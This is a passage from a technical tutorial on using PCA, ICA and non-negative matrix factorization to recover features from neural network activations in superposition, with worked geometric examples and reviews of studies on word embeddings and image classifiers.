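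In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested PCA on 28 artificial stripe-detecting filters that they built to differ in frequency, angle and phase, so they knew which properties it should recover. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, whether they kept three components or six, while ICA recovered all three properties. They suggest that PCA may have missed angle because its components must be perpendicular. In the first layer of InceptionV1, 16 principal components missed two of the seven properties they expected, stripe frequency and the contrast between green and red. Their evidence is informal, since they judged the matches by looking for expected properties in visualizations, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias.

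In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues automated the judgement by scoring each direction on how similar the five images with the largest readings along it are. They tested a 256-neuron layer of ResNet50, another image classifier. Directions from k-means, which groups activation vectors into clusters, scored higher than the neurons and the directions from PCA, ICA and NMF. The score was about the same for 128, 256 and 512 clusters, so the advantage did not come from having more directions than dimensions. It may have come from dropping the requirement that directions be perpendicular, but a score based on five images per direction also favours a method that groups similar activations.

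*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) argues most strongly for a PCA basis. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, explaining 80% of the variance took 42 principal components, compared with 2,782 neurons. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components also reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons did. In a separate test, 22 participants tried to tell a sequence of images, ordered along a component or a neuron, from a shuffled copy. On average, they did better with components in every layer.

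The variance figures follow from the definition of PCA, because no other 42 directions could explain more variance. The accuracy and user results are more informative and support the view that a few components summarize such a layer better than a few neurons do. But a participant could recognize an orderly sequence along a component even if it mixes several features, so these results are compatible with those of Bau and colleagues, who asked whether each direction in a complete basis matched a single concept.

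### Signs of failure and remaining uses

A researcher who looks only at the inputs with the largest readings can miss that a component mixes several features. Suppose PCA happens to return (1, 0) for the pentagon. The inputs with the largest readings nearly all contain feature 1. But a reading of 0.3 could come from feature 1 at a strength of 0.3, or from feature 2 or 5 at nearly full strength, and the negative end mixes features 3 and 4. A researcher should therefore also look at moderate readings and at both ends of each component. Unrelated examples among the moderate readings, or within a single end, suggest that the component is a mixture.

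Running PCA on two random halves of the data also helps. Components with nearly equal eigenvalues will often differ between the halves, even if they span the same subspace. A further test is to change the mix of inputs, for instance by including more computer code and less prose. If the components change direction, they depend on how often features occur in the data as well as on the feature directions. Stable components are not necessarily features, as the example with 6,144 random directions shows. A high share of explained variance is not good evidence that the components are features either, since all d components together always explain 100%.

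PCA remains useful for questions about variance. It shows how many dimensions are needed to approximate the activations to a given accuracy, and it finds directions with unusually large variance that could distort other analyses. It can isolate a property if the researcher chooses inputs that differ mainly in that property, because the property then accounts for most of the variance. It also serves as a baseline for other methods on language models. Compressing activations with PCA before searching for sparse features is riskier, because the same features must then share fewer dimensions.

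PCA is also the usual first step of ICA. Whitening divides the readings along each component by their standard deviation, which makes the covariance equal to the identity. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) explains that ICA then only has to find a rotation, and it chooses the one that makes the resulting components as statistically independent as possible. Covariance alone cannot measure this independence.

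## Running independent component analysis

Whitening leaves a rotation undetermined, and ICA selects it based on the shape of the data's distribution along each axis. *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presents ICA as an extension of PCA, which removes correlation between coordinates but no other kind of dependence.

Uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) gives the example of a point that lands on (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0) with equal probability. The coordinates have zero correlation, but whenever one is non-zero the other must be zero. ICA looks for a rotation that makes the coordinates independent. Turning the axes by 45 degrees works here, because each coordinate is then 0.71 or −0.71 and all four combinations are equally likely.

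### The procedure

Centring and whitening come first, and turn x into

z = D^(−1/2)Uᵀ(x − μ)

The columns of U are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix D holds their eigenvalues. If the features are independent and there are as many of them as dimensions, whitening makes the feature directions perpendicular, so ICA only has to find a rotation.

In the earlier example, the two features have equal variance and directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which are 45 degrees apart. Whitening compresses the activations along the first principal component and stretches them along the second. With the principal components as coordinate axes, the feature directions become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), perpendicular to each other and 45 degrees from each axis.

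To find the remaining rotation, ICA searches for the directions whose readings are least Gaussian. This relies on the central limit theorem, since a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves. A reading that mixes several features should therefore look more Gaussian than a reading of one feature.

A common measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, which for a reading y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a variable that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A feature that is active on 10% of inputs, with a strength uniform between 0 and 1, has an excess kurtosis of 13.3, which rises to about 1,795 if the feature is active on only 0.1% of inputs.

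Excess kurtosis is easy to calculate for mixtures. Suppose that y = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, where each sᵢ is a feature's coefficient rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the features are independent, and the squares of the weights sum to 1. If feature i has excess kurtosis kᵢ, then

excess kurtosis of y = a₁⁴k₁ + … + aₙ⁴kₙ

In the two-feature example, with both features active on 10% of inputs, a reading along either whitened feature direction has an excess kurtosis of 13.3. A reading halfway between them, where PCA puts its components, weights each feature by 0.71, so each contributes a quarter of its kurtosis and the total is 6.6.

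FastICA, the usual algorithm, starts from a random unit vector v and repeatedly replaces it with

v⁺ = E[z g(v·z)] − E[g′(v·z)]v

rescaled to length one, where E[·] is the average over inputs. The function g is the derivative of whatever function measures non-Gaussianity. For kurtosis, g(u) = u³ and the update is E[z(v·z)³] − 3v. The algorithm stops when v no longer changes direction.

When there are as many features as dimensions, the kurtosis update cubes the coordinate of v along each whitened feature direction and multiplies the result by that feature's kurtosis, so the largest coordinate soon dominates. With two features of equal kurtosis, a start at (0.8, 0.6) leads to (0.92, 0.39), then (0.997, 0.075), then (1.000, 0.0004), which isolates the first feature in three steps.

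A few extreme readings can determine the value of kurtosis, so Hyvärinen and Oja recommend alternatives such as log cosh(u), which has derivative tanh(u) and grows only linearly for large readings. Neural networks do produce extreme activations, and *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that ordinary FastICA often fails to converge on language model activations partly for this reason. But when a feature is active on only one input in a thousand, a few extreme readings may be what the researcher is looking for.

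To find more components, FastICA must keep the search from returning to a direction it has already found. The deflation version finds components one at a time and keeps each new one perpendicular to the earlier ones. The symmetric version updates all d vectors together and, after each step, replaces them with a nearby set of perpendicular vectors. This keeps errors in early components from accumulating in later ones.

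ICA produces an unmixing matrix. Multiplying an activation by this matrix gives the feature coefficients, and the columns of its inverse estimate the feature directions. In the two-feature example, the rows of the unmixing matrix are proportional to (1, −1) and (0, 1), while the columns of the inverse are proportional to (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). A researcher who compares the rows with known feature directions will wrongly conclude that ICA has failed.

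### What ICA guarantees without superposition

Comon proved that if W is square and invertible and the features are independent, the activations determine W up to the order and scale of its columns if and only if at most one feature is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal (2024) note in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that the result also covers fewer features than dimensions, provided the feature directions are linearly independent. Two Gaussian features cannot be separated because, once whitened, they form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

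Sparse features are far from Gaussian, so ICA solves the problem that PCA can't. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle write in *An introduction to independent component analysis* that independence removes the "rotational invariance of PCA". ICA doesn't require the feature directions to be perpendicular or the features to have different variances.

Rare features also fare better. In the earlier example, ten features are active on 10% of inputs and one is active on 0.1%. Whitening gives the rare feature the same variance as the others, and its kurtosis is more than a hundred times theirs, so ICA should find it easily. This works only if the researcher keeps all the dimensions. Hyvärinen and Oja suggest dropping low-variance components during whitening to reduce noise and overfitting, which here would remove the rare feature before ICA runs.

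ICA's guarantee depends on independence, which real features often lack. ICA forces its components to be uncorrelated, so if the features for fur and ears have correlated coefficients, at most one of them can be a component, even in a layer where each feature has its own neuron. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) replaces independence with a weaker condition and finds that non-Gaussianity alone then no longer guarantees a unique answer.

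### The pentagon and the cross

Whitening makes the variance equal in every direction, but it can't make n feature directions perpendicular in d dimensions when n is greater than d. The squared lengths of the whitened feature directions are the leverages hᵢ defined earlier, which sum to d. A reading along feature i's whitened direction gives that feature a weight of √hᵢ, so the feature contributes hᵢ² times its own excess kurtosis to the reading's excess kurtosis. Without superposition, hᵢ is 1 and the reading has the feature's full excess kurtosis.

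The pentagon already has equal variance in every direction, so whitening only rescales it. For a unit vector v at angle θ to w₁, the squares of the five overlaps v·wᵢ always sum to 2.5. Their fourth powers sum to

cos⁴θ + cos⁴(θ − 72°) + … + cos⁴(θ − 288°) = 1.875

at every angle as well. The excess kurtosis is therefore 13.3 × 1.875/2.5² = 4.0 in every direction. Every reading is clearly non-Gaussian, but none is more so than another.

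With exact averages, the kurtosis version of FastICA would return its starting vector unchanged after one step and meet its convergence test. On a finite sample, it moves to the direction where the kurtosis happens to be largest, so the components differ from one sample to the next, as they do for PCA.

Switching to log cosh helps very little, because its average varies by well under 1% across directions in the pentagon. The least Gaussian directions by this measure are also perpendicular to a feature direction, because projecting onto such a direction removes one of the five features entirely. Whatever the measure, ICA returns perpendicular directions, and no two of the pentagon's feature directions are perpendicular, so it can return at most one of them.

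A method that used the data's fifth-order statistics could still identify all five feature directions, including their signs. The cubes of the overlaps sum to zero at every angle, but the fifth powers sum to 0.31 along each feature direction and −0.31 along its opposite.

*Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (2026) shows how much data such a search may need. Xiao, Fang and colleagues mix ten independent sources into two dimensions along equally spaced lines, and assume that the researcher knows everything except the angle of the whole arrangement. Every reading has the same excess kurtosis, 0.6, so fourth-order statistics contain no information about the angle. The full distribution determines the angle, up to the 18-degree spacing of the lines. But estimating it to within 4.5 degrees, with a 75% chance of success at any angle, takes at least about 60 million observations, and the requirement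 grows exponentially with the number of sources.

The sources in that study have a smooth, symmetric distribution, so every observation mixes all ten. Sparse features are much easier to recover, because inputs with only one active feature lie exactly on a spoke, and a third of the inputs in the pentagon are of this kind. ICA fails on the pentagon because its measure of non-Gaussianity does not use this structure.

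On the cross, ICA does better. The squares of the overlaps sum to 2 in every direction, but the fourth powers sum to 2 along the axes and only 1 along the diagonals. With features active on 10% of inputs, the excess kurtosis is 6.6 along the axes and 3.3 along the diagonals, so ICA finds the correct axes.

Comon's guarantee applies exactly to the cross's two independent coordinates. Each opposed pair of features counts as one source that can be positive or negative, so a researcher who looks only at the positive end of each component will miss two of the four features.

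### 6,144 features in 768 dimensions

ICA would look better in a large layer than it does in the pentagon example. Suppose that 6,144 independent features share 768 dimensions, each feature is active on 0.1% of inputs, and the feature directions form a unit-norm tight frame. The directions then have length one and are spread so evenly that the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA again cannot single any out. About six features are active on a typical input.

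Each feature has a leverage of 768/6,144 = 1/8, so it contributes 1,795/64 ≈ 28 to the excess kurtosis along its own direction. If the frame otherwise resembles a set of random directions, the other 6,143 features together add less than 1. Along a randomly chosen direction, the fourth powers of the overlaps with the feature directions sum to about 0.031, so the excess kurtosis is about 0.9. Superposition therefore reduces the excess kurtosis along a feature direction from 1,795 to about 28, which is still about 32 times the value along a random direction.

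This ratio is roughly d²/(3n), so it depends on the number of dimensions as well as the crowding. In 768 dimensions, the feature directions would stand out until n approached d²/3, or about 197,000 features. In the pentagon, the ratio is roughly 0.27, so the lack of a preferred direction there is specific to packing five features into a plane. With 6,144 features in 768 dimensions, every feature direction is within about a degree of a local peak in kurtosis, and ICA could find any of them.

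ICA can't find all the features, because its components must be perpendicular in the whitened space and there are only 768 of them. The components also don't line up exactly with the features they correspond to, because feature directions in a layer with superposition are only nearly perpendicular.

The size of the tilt depends on the version of FastICA. With deflation, the first component can match a feature almost exactly. By the 385th component, half of a typical remaining feature's squared length lies in the directions already used, so the closest available component is 45 degrees from the feature and has an excess kurtosis of about 7. After about 630 components, a typical remaining feature contributes less excess kurtosis than the background of 0.9. The last hundred or so components are therefore likely to be mixtures, even though thousands of features have not been found.

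The symmetric version spreads the error evenly. If its 768 vectors start near 768 different feature directions and it then makes them perpendicular, each ends up about 32 degrees from its feature, with an overlap of 0.85. That feature still contributes about 15 to the component's excess kurtosis. The highest readings would mostly come from one feature, so a researcher could label the component correctly from its top examples. Moderate readings would contain a lot of interference from other features.

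Since all the features in this example are equally prominent, the starting vectors determine which 768 ICA finds. A second run from a different random start would find a largely different set, with only about one component in eight matching the same feature as before. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't necessarily mean the components are noise, because each run may find different genuine features. Agreement is weaker evidence, since ICA could find the same few hundred features every time if they are much rarer or stronger than the rest.

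### Overcomplete ICA

The limit of d components comes from the algorithm's use of perpendicular axes, but independence can determine many more directions. Wang and Seigal restate a theorem that Eriksson and Koivunen proved in 2004: when no source is Gaussian, the distribution of the activations determines the columns of W, up to order and scale, if and only if no two columns lie on the same line. The theorem holds for any number of columns. The pentagon satisfies this condition, and so do 6,144 directions in general position. The cross does not, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie on the same line, so independence alone is not enough to distinguish two opposed features from a single signed one.

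When one source is Gaussian, ICA may not have a unique answer. Wang and Seigal give an example with three sources in two dimensions, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the source along (1, 1) is Gaussian. Three independent sources along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2) could produce exactly the same data. Wang and Seigal prove that, for a generic W with one Gaussian source, the answer is unique for up to d(d − 1)/2 sources, which is 294,528 in 768 dimensions, and that uniqueness fails soon after that.

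Real activations include a residue that no feature explains, and that residue may be roughly Gaussian. But the ambiguity affects only the directions of the Gaussian sources. The directions of the non-Gaussian sources remain unique, by a classical result that Wang and Seigal use in their proof, so Gaussian noise doesn't make the feature directions unidentifiable.

Finding the directions is harder than proving that they are unique. One approach is to estimate the fourth cumulant tensor, a four-dimensional array of all the activations' fourth-order statistics, and split it into one term for each source. Wang and Seigal do this and then use the covariance to find the Gaussian source's direction. They tested the method on synthetic data, small image patches and protein measurements. For a layer with 768 dimensions, a researcher must estimate about 15 billion distinct entries in the array.

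*Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (Podosinnikova, Perry et al., 2019) instead recovers the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. The method requires these matrices to be linearly independent, and symmetric d-by-d matrices form a space with d(d + 1)/2 dimensions, so it can handle at most d(d + 1)/2 sources. The limit is 295,296 for d = 768, far more than 6,144, but only 3 for d = 2, so this method also cannot recover the pentagon.

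Even a perfect overcomplete ICA would recover only the dictionary. Wang and Seigal point out that with more sources than observed dimensions, the mixing may still be recoverable but the sources are not. Ordinary ICA computes the coefficients by inverting the matrix of directions, but by the earlier rank argument, no linear map can recover them all when n > d.

### ICA on word embeddings

Ordinary ICA has produced readable components from word embeddings. Two studies used embeddings with a few hundred dimensions and compared ICA with PCA or with the original coordinates.

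In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) trained 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings on a large corpus, mostly of news, and ran FastICA with 512 components. The components were often very specific. There were separate ones for years, percentages, basketball scores and the surnames of famous people called David.

They measured interpretability with a word intruder test. Each question asked which of five words was the intruder: four were the most extreme words at one end of a component, and the fifth came from another component. Testing both ends of 512 components gave 1,024 questions, and guessing would get about 20% of them right. Human annotators found the intruder 42% of the time for ICA components and 31% for the original dimensions. After allowing for lucky guesses, these scores correspond to about 27% of ends being coherent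 for ICA and 14% for the original dimensions.

Musil and Mareček also gave the test to the language model GPT-3.5. They asked each question with the words in five different orders and required at least three correct answers. GPT-3.5 found the intruder in 467 cases for ICA, 292 for the original, unrotated dimensions and 274 for PCA.

The percentages look low partly because most components had a meaning at only one end. About 361 of the 512 were one-sided, meaning that more than 70% of the words for which the component was the strongest lay on the same side. Features with non-negative coefficients would produce one-sided components if each component followed one feature. If the embeddings stored features in opposed pairs, as in the cross, both ends would usually have a clear meaning. Musil and Mareček suggest that the remaining components are mostly noise, but components that mix features that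 ICA did not find would also lack a clear side.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran a similar intruder test on 300-dimensional embeddings, scoring each axis by how clearly the intruder stood apart from the top five words. ICA scored 1.57, PCA scored 1.13, and varimax, an older method that rotates axes towards simpler patterns, scored 1.26. A word's vector often had large readings on only a few ICA axes. *Ferrari*, for example, was high on an axis for cars and another for Italian things. When Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the few largest readings for each word and set the rest to zero, ICA also did best on average in tests of word analogy and word similarity. This is better evidence that the readings are useful, because the intruder test depends only on the extreme words.

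To test whether the axes were the same across languages, they then ran ICA separately on embeddings of 50,000 words in each of seven languages. They matched the axes by how strongly their values correlated across translated words. Many axes had a clear counterpart in the other languages, including ones for first names, ships and the sea, and plants. Matches between the PCA axes were much weaker. ICA axes from the contextual language model BERT and from several image networks also corresponded to those from word embeddings.

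| Share of words matched to the correct translation | ICA | PCA | Least squares, trained on translation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained embeddings | 19.5% | 0.9% | 84.7% |
| The same, after random linear transformations | 18.6% | 0.6% | 55.3% |
| Embeddings aligned across languages beforehand | 43.3% | 2.1% | 78.9% |
| The same, after random linear transformations | 43.3% | 0.4% | 51.4% |

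The table shows average accuracy from English into five other languages. ICA is far more accurate than PCA but much less accurate than a mapping learned from translation pairs. Its accuracy barely changes under a random linear transformation, because whitening undoes any such transformation up to a rotation, and the search then finds the rotation. This makes ICA well suited to embeddings and other layers whose original coordinates have no special status.

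Agreement across languages and between runs is hard to explain if ICA's axes are arbitrary. Musil and Mareček found that a large proportion of components in one run correlated strongly with exactly one component in another. In the example with 6,144 equally prominent features, only about an eighth would have matched. Word embeddings may contain fewer than 6,144 features, or some of their features may be prominent enough for ICA to find them in every run. Neither study can distinguish these possibilities because the number of components can't exceed the number of dimensions, as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge.

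## Running non-negative matrix factorization

In NMF, the researcher chooses the number of directions, k, which can exceed the number of neurons, d. Most interpretability research has nevertheless used a k far below d, and the best-known example typically used about six directions.

### Neuron groups in a single image

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) wanted to summarize what the image classifier GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) detects in a picture. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, so it applies the same detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. A layer's output for one picture is therefore a three-dimensional block of numbers, which in one of the layers they used has 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels. They flattened this block into a matrix with 196 rows, one for each position, and 528 columns, one for each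 channel. Each row is an activation vector with d = 528.

NMF approximates this matrix with a few "neuron groups", six by default in the code they released. Each group has a direction, which is a list of channel weights, and a map of how strongly the group is present at each position. They illustrated each group with feature visualization, which generates an image that produces a large reading along the group's direction. They also estimated each group's effect on the classification. For a picture of a dog and a cat, two of the six groups each added about 3.75 to the score for "Labrador retriever" and slightly lowered the score for "tiger cat".

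"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" gives two reasons for requiring non-negative numbers. The constraint fits the data, because the outputs of a ReLU network are never negative. It also produced groups that seemed "more independent and semantically meaningful", although they represented the activations less efficiently. The paper offers the second reason as an impression from experience and does not measure it.

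Olah and colleagues meant the groups to explain the network's behaviour on one image, not to list the layer's features. They say that reusing the groups on another image would not be effective and that each image needs its own factorization. They contrast this with research on "globally" meaningful directions. Working on one image makes superposition less of a problem, because a single picture contains only a small share of the features a layer can represent. But six groups are still very few, and NMF, like PCA, can merge features that appear together. A dog's fur and ears might form one group, while a picture of a fur coat might produce a different group for fur.

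### The objective and the updates

Let X be the N × d activation matrix. NMF looks for an N × k matrix A and a k × d matrix H, both without negative entries, that minimize

‖X − AH‖²

which is the sum of the squared entries of X − AH. Each row of H is a direction, and each row of A holds the coefficients for one input. If NMF recovered the features perfectly, the rows of H would be the feature directions and A would contain the feature coefficients.

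The usual algorithm comes from Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. It starts from random positive matrices and alternates between two updates:

A ← A ⊙ (XHᵀ) / (AHHᵀ)

H ← H ⊙ (AᵀX) / (AᵀAH)

Here ⊙ and the division both work entry by entry. The update to A multiplies each coefficient by its direction's dot product with the data, divided by that direction's dot product with the current reconstruction.

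For example, suppose the directions are fixed at (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the activation vector is (3, 1), so the correct coefficients are 2 and 1. Starting both coefficients at 1 gives the reconstruction (2, 1). The activation vector's dot products with the two directions are 3 and 4, and the reconstruction's are 2 and 3. Multiplying the coefficients by the ratios 3/2 and 4/3 gives 1.5 and 1.33, which reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.14. The next update gives 1.59 and 1.28, and further updates slowly bring the coefficients toward 2 and 1.

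These updates are gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry, chosen so that the subtraction turns into a multiplication. Multiplying by a non-negative ratio can't produce a negative number, so the constraint needs no separate enforcement. An entry that reaches exactly zero also stays there. Lee and Seung prove that the error never increases, and they give a similar algorithm that measures error by the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Cho, 2025) is a guide to the proofs.

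The updates can settle at a poor solution even if they never increase the error. Lin points out in *On the Convergence of Multiplicative Update Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that no one had proved that the squared-error updates reach even a stationary point, a necessary condition for a local minimum. Finding the best solution is harder still. Hsu's lecture notes, *Non-negative matrix factorization*, cite a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether an exact factorization of a given rank exists. In practice, researchers run NMF from several starting points or choose the starting matrices carefully.

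The choice of k matters more than the choice of algorithm. PCA's first six components stay the same when a seventh is added, but NMF recomputes every group when k changes, so one group may split or several may change at once. The best achievable error never rises as k grows, so choosing k by lowest error favours the largest k. Olah and colleagues wanted a number of groups that a person could take in. That is a sensible way to choose k for a display, but it is unrelated to how many features the layer represents.

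### Directions for a whole dataset

To find directions that apply to more than one image, a researcher can stack activation vectors from many images and factorize them together. Hilton and colleagues did this in 2020 for an agent trained to play a video game. In image classification, the best-known method of this kind is CRAFT. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) presents it as a way to automatically extract the concepts a model uses and then estimate how much each one matters.

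*Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) follows CRAFT. It cuts images into patches, passes each patch through a trained network, and applies NMF to the pooled activations. It then freezes the resulting directions and uses them to describe every image. Unlike the neuron groups, these directions are meant to have the same meaning across images, so it matters more whether they match the network's own features.

*FACE* (2025) ties the directions more closely to the network by adding a term to the NMF objective that encourages the factorization to preserve the classifier's predictions as well as its activations. This can prevent NMF from discarding a small but important part of the activations. But two factorizations with the same product AH give the classifier identical activations and therefore identical predictions, so comparing predictions can't determine which of them contains the features.

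*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) argues more broadly that many existing methods do not reliably recover a canonical set of features, and calls for methods that guarantee uniqueness. For NMF, the reason is easiest to see geometrically.

### Enclosing the data in a cone

The non-negative weighted sums of k directions form a cone with its tip at the origin and at most k edges. *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) describes NMF as a search for such a cone. An exact factorization of rank k is a cone that contains every activation vector and whose edges have no negative coordinates. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) applies this picture to concept extraction more generally and finds that the unsupervised methods differ only in how they constrain the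 directions and coefficients.

The pentagon and the cross both have negative coordinates, so plain NMF can't represent them. Consider instead a layer with three neurons and four features:

w₁ = (1, 0, 1), w₂ = (0, 1, 1), w₃ = (2, 1, 1), w₄ = (1, 2, 1)

To keep the numbers simple, the feature directions here don't have length one. Suppose each feature is sometimes active alone. If we divide every activation vector by the third neuron's output, the features lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), the corners of a tilted square. Inputs with several active features fall inside the square or on its sides.

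At rank 2, no cone contains all the data, but if each feature appears alone equally often, at full strength, the best approximation still accounts for 96% of the activations' total squared length. One such solution has edges along (1.18, 0.18, 0.58) and (0.18, 1.18, 0.58), with coefficients (1, 0) for feature 1, (0, 1) for feature 2, (1.54, 0.54) for feature 3 and (0.54, 1.54) for feature 4. The inputs with the largest coefficients on the first edge contain feature 3, although that edge is the approximation of feature 1. The reconstruction error is low even though only two directions represent four features.

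From rank 3 upwards, exact solutions exist, and there are too many of them:

| Rank | Directions that fit every activation exactly | Features among them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | none |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1), (3, 0, 1), (0, 3, 1) | none |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) | w₁ and w₂ |
| 4 | (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) | all four |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1), (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1), (2, 2, 1) | none |

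The neuron axes fit because each activation vector is a list of non-negative neuron outputs. The directions in the next row form a large triangle around the square. With them, feature 1 is two thirds of (0, 0, 1) plus one third of (3, 0, 1), and the other features are similar mixtures. The third solution happens to include two real features, which combine with (1, 1, 0), the difference between w₃ and w₁, to give the other two. No exact rank-3 solution can include more than two features, because building the fourth feature from the other three would require a negative coefficient.

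Rank 4 allows one component per feature, and the true directions fit the data exactly. The directions in the last row also fit exactly. They form an upright square around the tilted square formed by the true directions, and each true direction is the midpoint of one side of the upright square. For example, w₁ is half of (0, 0, 1) plus half of (2, 0, 1). Both sets of directions give zero error, so the NMF objective cannot be used to tell which set is correct.

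The same thing happens in any layer with non-negative activations. Once k reaches d, NMF can reconstruct the activations exactly by using the neuron axes as its directions and the activations themselves as its coefficients. Any additional directions can be arbitrary. If k is at most d, NMF returns too few directions for a layer in superposition. If k is d or more, other exact solutions have the same reconstruction error as the features. NMF therefore allows k to be set above d, but doing so doesn't make it find the features.

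### Conditions that make the answer unique

Donoho and Stodden asked when NMF would identify the correct parts of an image, as Lee and Seung had claimed it could. Whether NMF has a unique solution depends partly on how many zeros the data contain. If every neuron's output is always above some positive value, the data lie well inside the cone formed by the neuron axes. Axes tilted slightly towards the centre still enclose the data, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. Activations after a ReLU contain many zeros, so they are better suited to NMF in this respect. But in the four-feature layer, the solution is still not unique, even though each of the first two neurons is sometimes zero.

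Their theorem guarantees a unique answer, apart from order and scale, under stronger conditions. Each image must consist of several parts, each in one of several positions, and the dataset must include every combination of positions. Each part must also have, for each position, a pixel that is on only when the part is in that position. They tested this on 256 synthetic images of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions. The figure's torso violated the conditions because it was present in every image, and faint copies of it appeared in several of the recovered parts.

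In a neural network, the pixel condition would mean that each feature has a neuron that responds to no other feature. A researcher who could find these neurons would have little need for NMF to identify the features. Donoho and Stodden note that the condition makes the parts linearly independent, so there can't be more parts than pixels. The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude superposition.

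*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists uniqueness guarantees among NMF's strengths. It gives a different condition for them, that each feature appears in at least one sufficiently pure example. Sparse features often satisfy this, since many inputs have only one active feature. But the four-feature layer satisfies it too, and the table shows that plain NMF has several exact solutions there, so pure examples help only if the method uses them.

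One way to do this is to require every direction to match an observed activation vector. In the four-feature layer, any exact solution must then include all four edges of the data's cone, so at rank 4 those edges are the only exact solution. *Intersecting Faces* (Ge and Zou, 2015) reports that this restricted problem, called separable NMF, has provably correct algorithms, whereas general NMF has few guarantees. With real activations, though, noise or a few unusual inputs can create false edges.

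A method that finds only the edges of the cone also misses any feature that lies inside it. Suppose the layer has a fifth feature with direction (1, 1, 1), at the centre of the square. This direction is half of w₁ plus half of w₄, so the other four features can reproduce it exactly. This problem should be less common in a layer with hundreds of neurons, because a randomly placed point in a high-dimensional space rarely lies inside the convex hull of a few thousand others.

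Sparsity can identify even a feature inside the cone. Non-negative sparse coding adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients and fixes the length of every direction at one, so that longer directions can't be used to reduce the penalty. By the triangle inequality, a vector has the lowest penalty when a single direction points along it. With the true directions, the penalty for feature 1 at full strength is 1.41, its own length. With the upright square, it is 1.62, because two directions are needed to represent the feature. The penalty for the fifth feature is 1.73 if it has its own direction and 1.93 if w₁ and w₄ represent it together.

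The penalty favours the true directions when many inputs have only one active feature, but it doesn't always determine the coefficients. In the four-feature layer, w₁ + w₄ and w₂ + w₃ are both (2, 2, 2), so the two pairs produce the same activation with the same penalty. The coefficients are unique only under further conditions on the directions and on how many features can be active together.

### Activations with negative values

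Plain NMF approximates activations as sums of non-negative terms, so it applies only to layers whose outputs are never negative. This includes ReLU layers but excludes the residual stream of a transformer and the MLP neurons of most current language models, whose activation functions allow negative outputs.

The simplest workaround is to set negative values to zero, but this discards part of the activation. Adding a constant to every neuron avoids that loss but makes all the outputs positive, which is the case where Donoho and Stodden found infinitely many solutions. The constant is also present in every example, like the stick figure's torso.

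A researcher could also give each neuron two columns, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. This keeps all the information, but the features' individual contributions no longer sum to the values in the columns. In the earlier cross example, opposed features with strengths 0.7 and 0.4 gave a horizontal coordinate of 0.3, which splits into (0.3, 0). Splitting each feature's contribution before adding them would give (0.7, 0.4). The features cancel before the split, so the linear model fails exactly when features interfere. Barez and colleagues also warn that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations.

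Semi-non-negative matrix factorization (semi-NMF) requires the coefficients to be non-negative but lets the directions have negative entries. This fits the linear model well, since features have non-negative strengths but can raise or lower a neuron's output. Sparse autoencoders typically use signed directions and non-negative coefficients too.

Dropping the constraint also allows more solutions that fit equally well. If semi-NMF represents an activation as a times direction z₁ plus b times direction z₂, the same activation is (a + b) times z₁ plus b times (z₂ − z₁), and these coefficients are also non-negative. Replacing z₂ with z₂ − z₁ and adjusting the coefficients this way throughout the dataset therefore leaves the error unchanged. Semi-NMF always allows this replacement, even when k is far below d, whereas plain NMF allows it only if z₂ − z₁ has no negative entries. Donoho and Stodden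 make the same point geometrically, noting that without a constraint on the directions, a larger cone can always replace the original.

In the pentagon example, semi-NMF can fit every activation exactly with any three directions 120 degrees apart, because their non-negative combinations cover the whole plane. In d dimensions, d + 1 suitably placed directions are enough for a perfect fit. At rank 5, semi-NMF could return the pentagon's true directions, but many other sets of directions reconstruct the activations equally well. Selecting among them requires a further constraint, and the choice of constraint largely determines which directions semi-NMF finds.

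### Semi-NMF on language models

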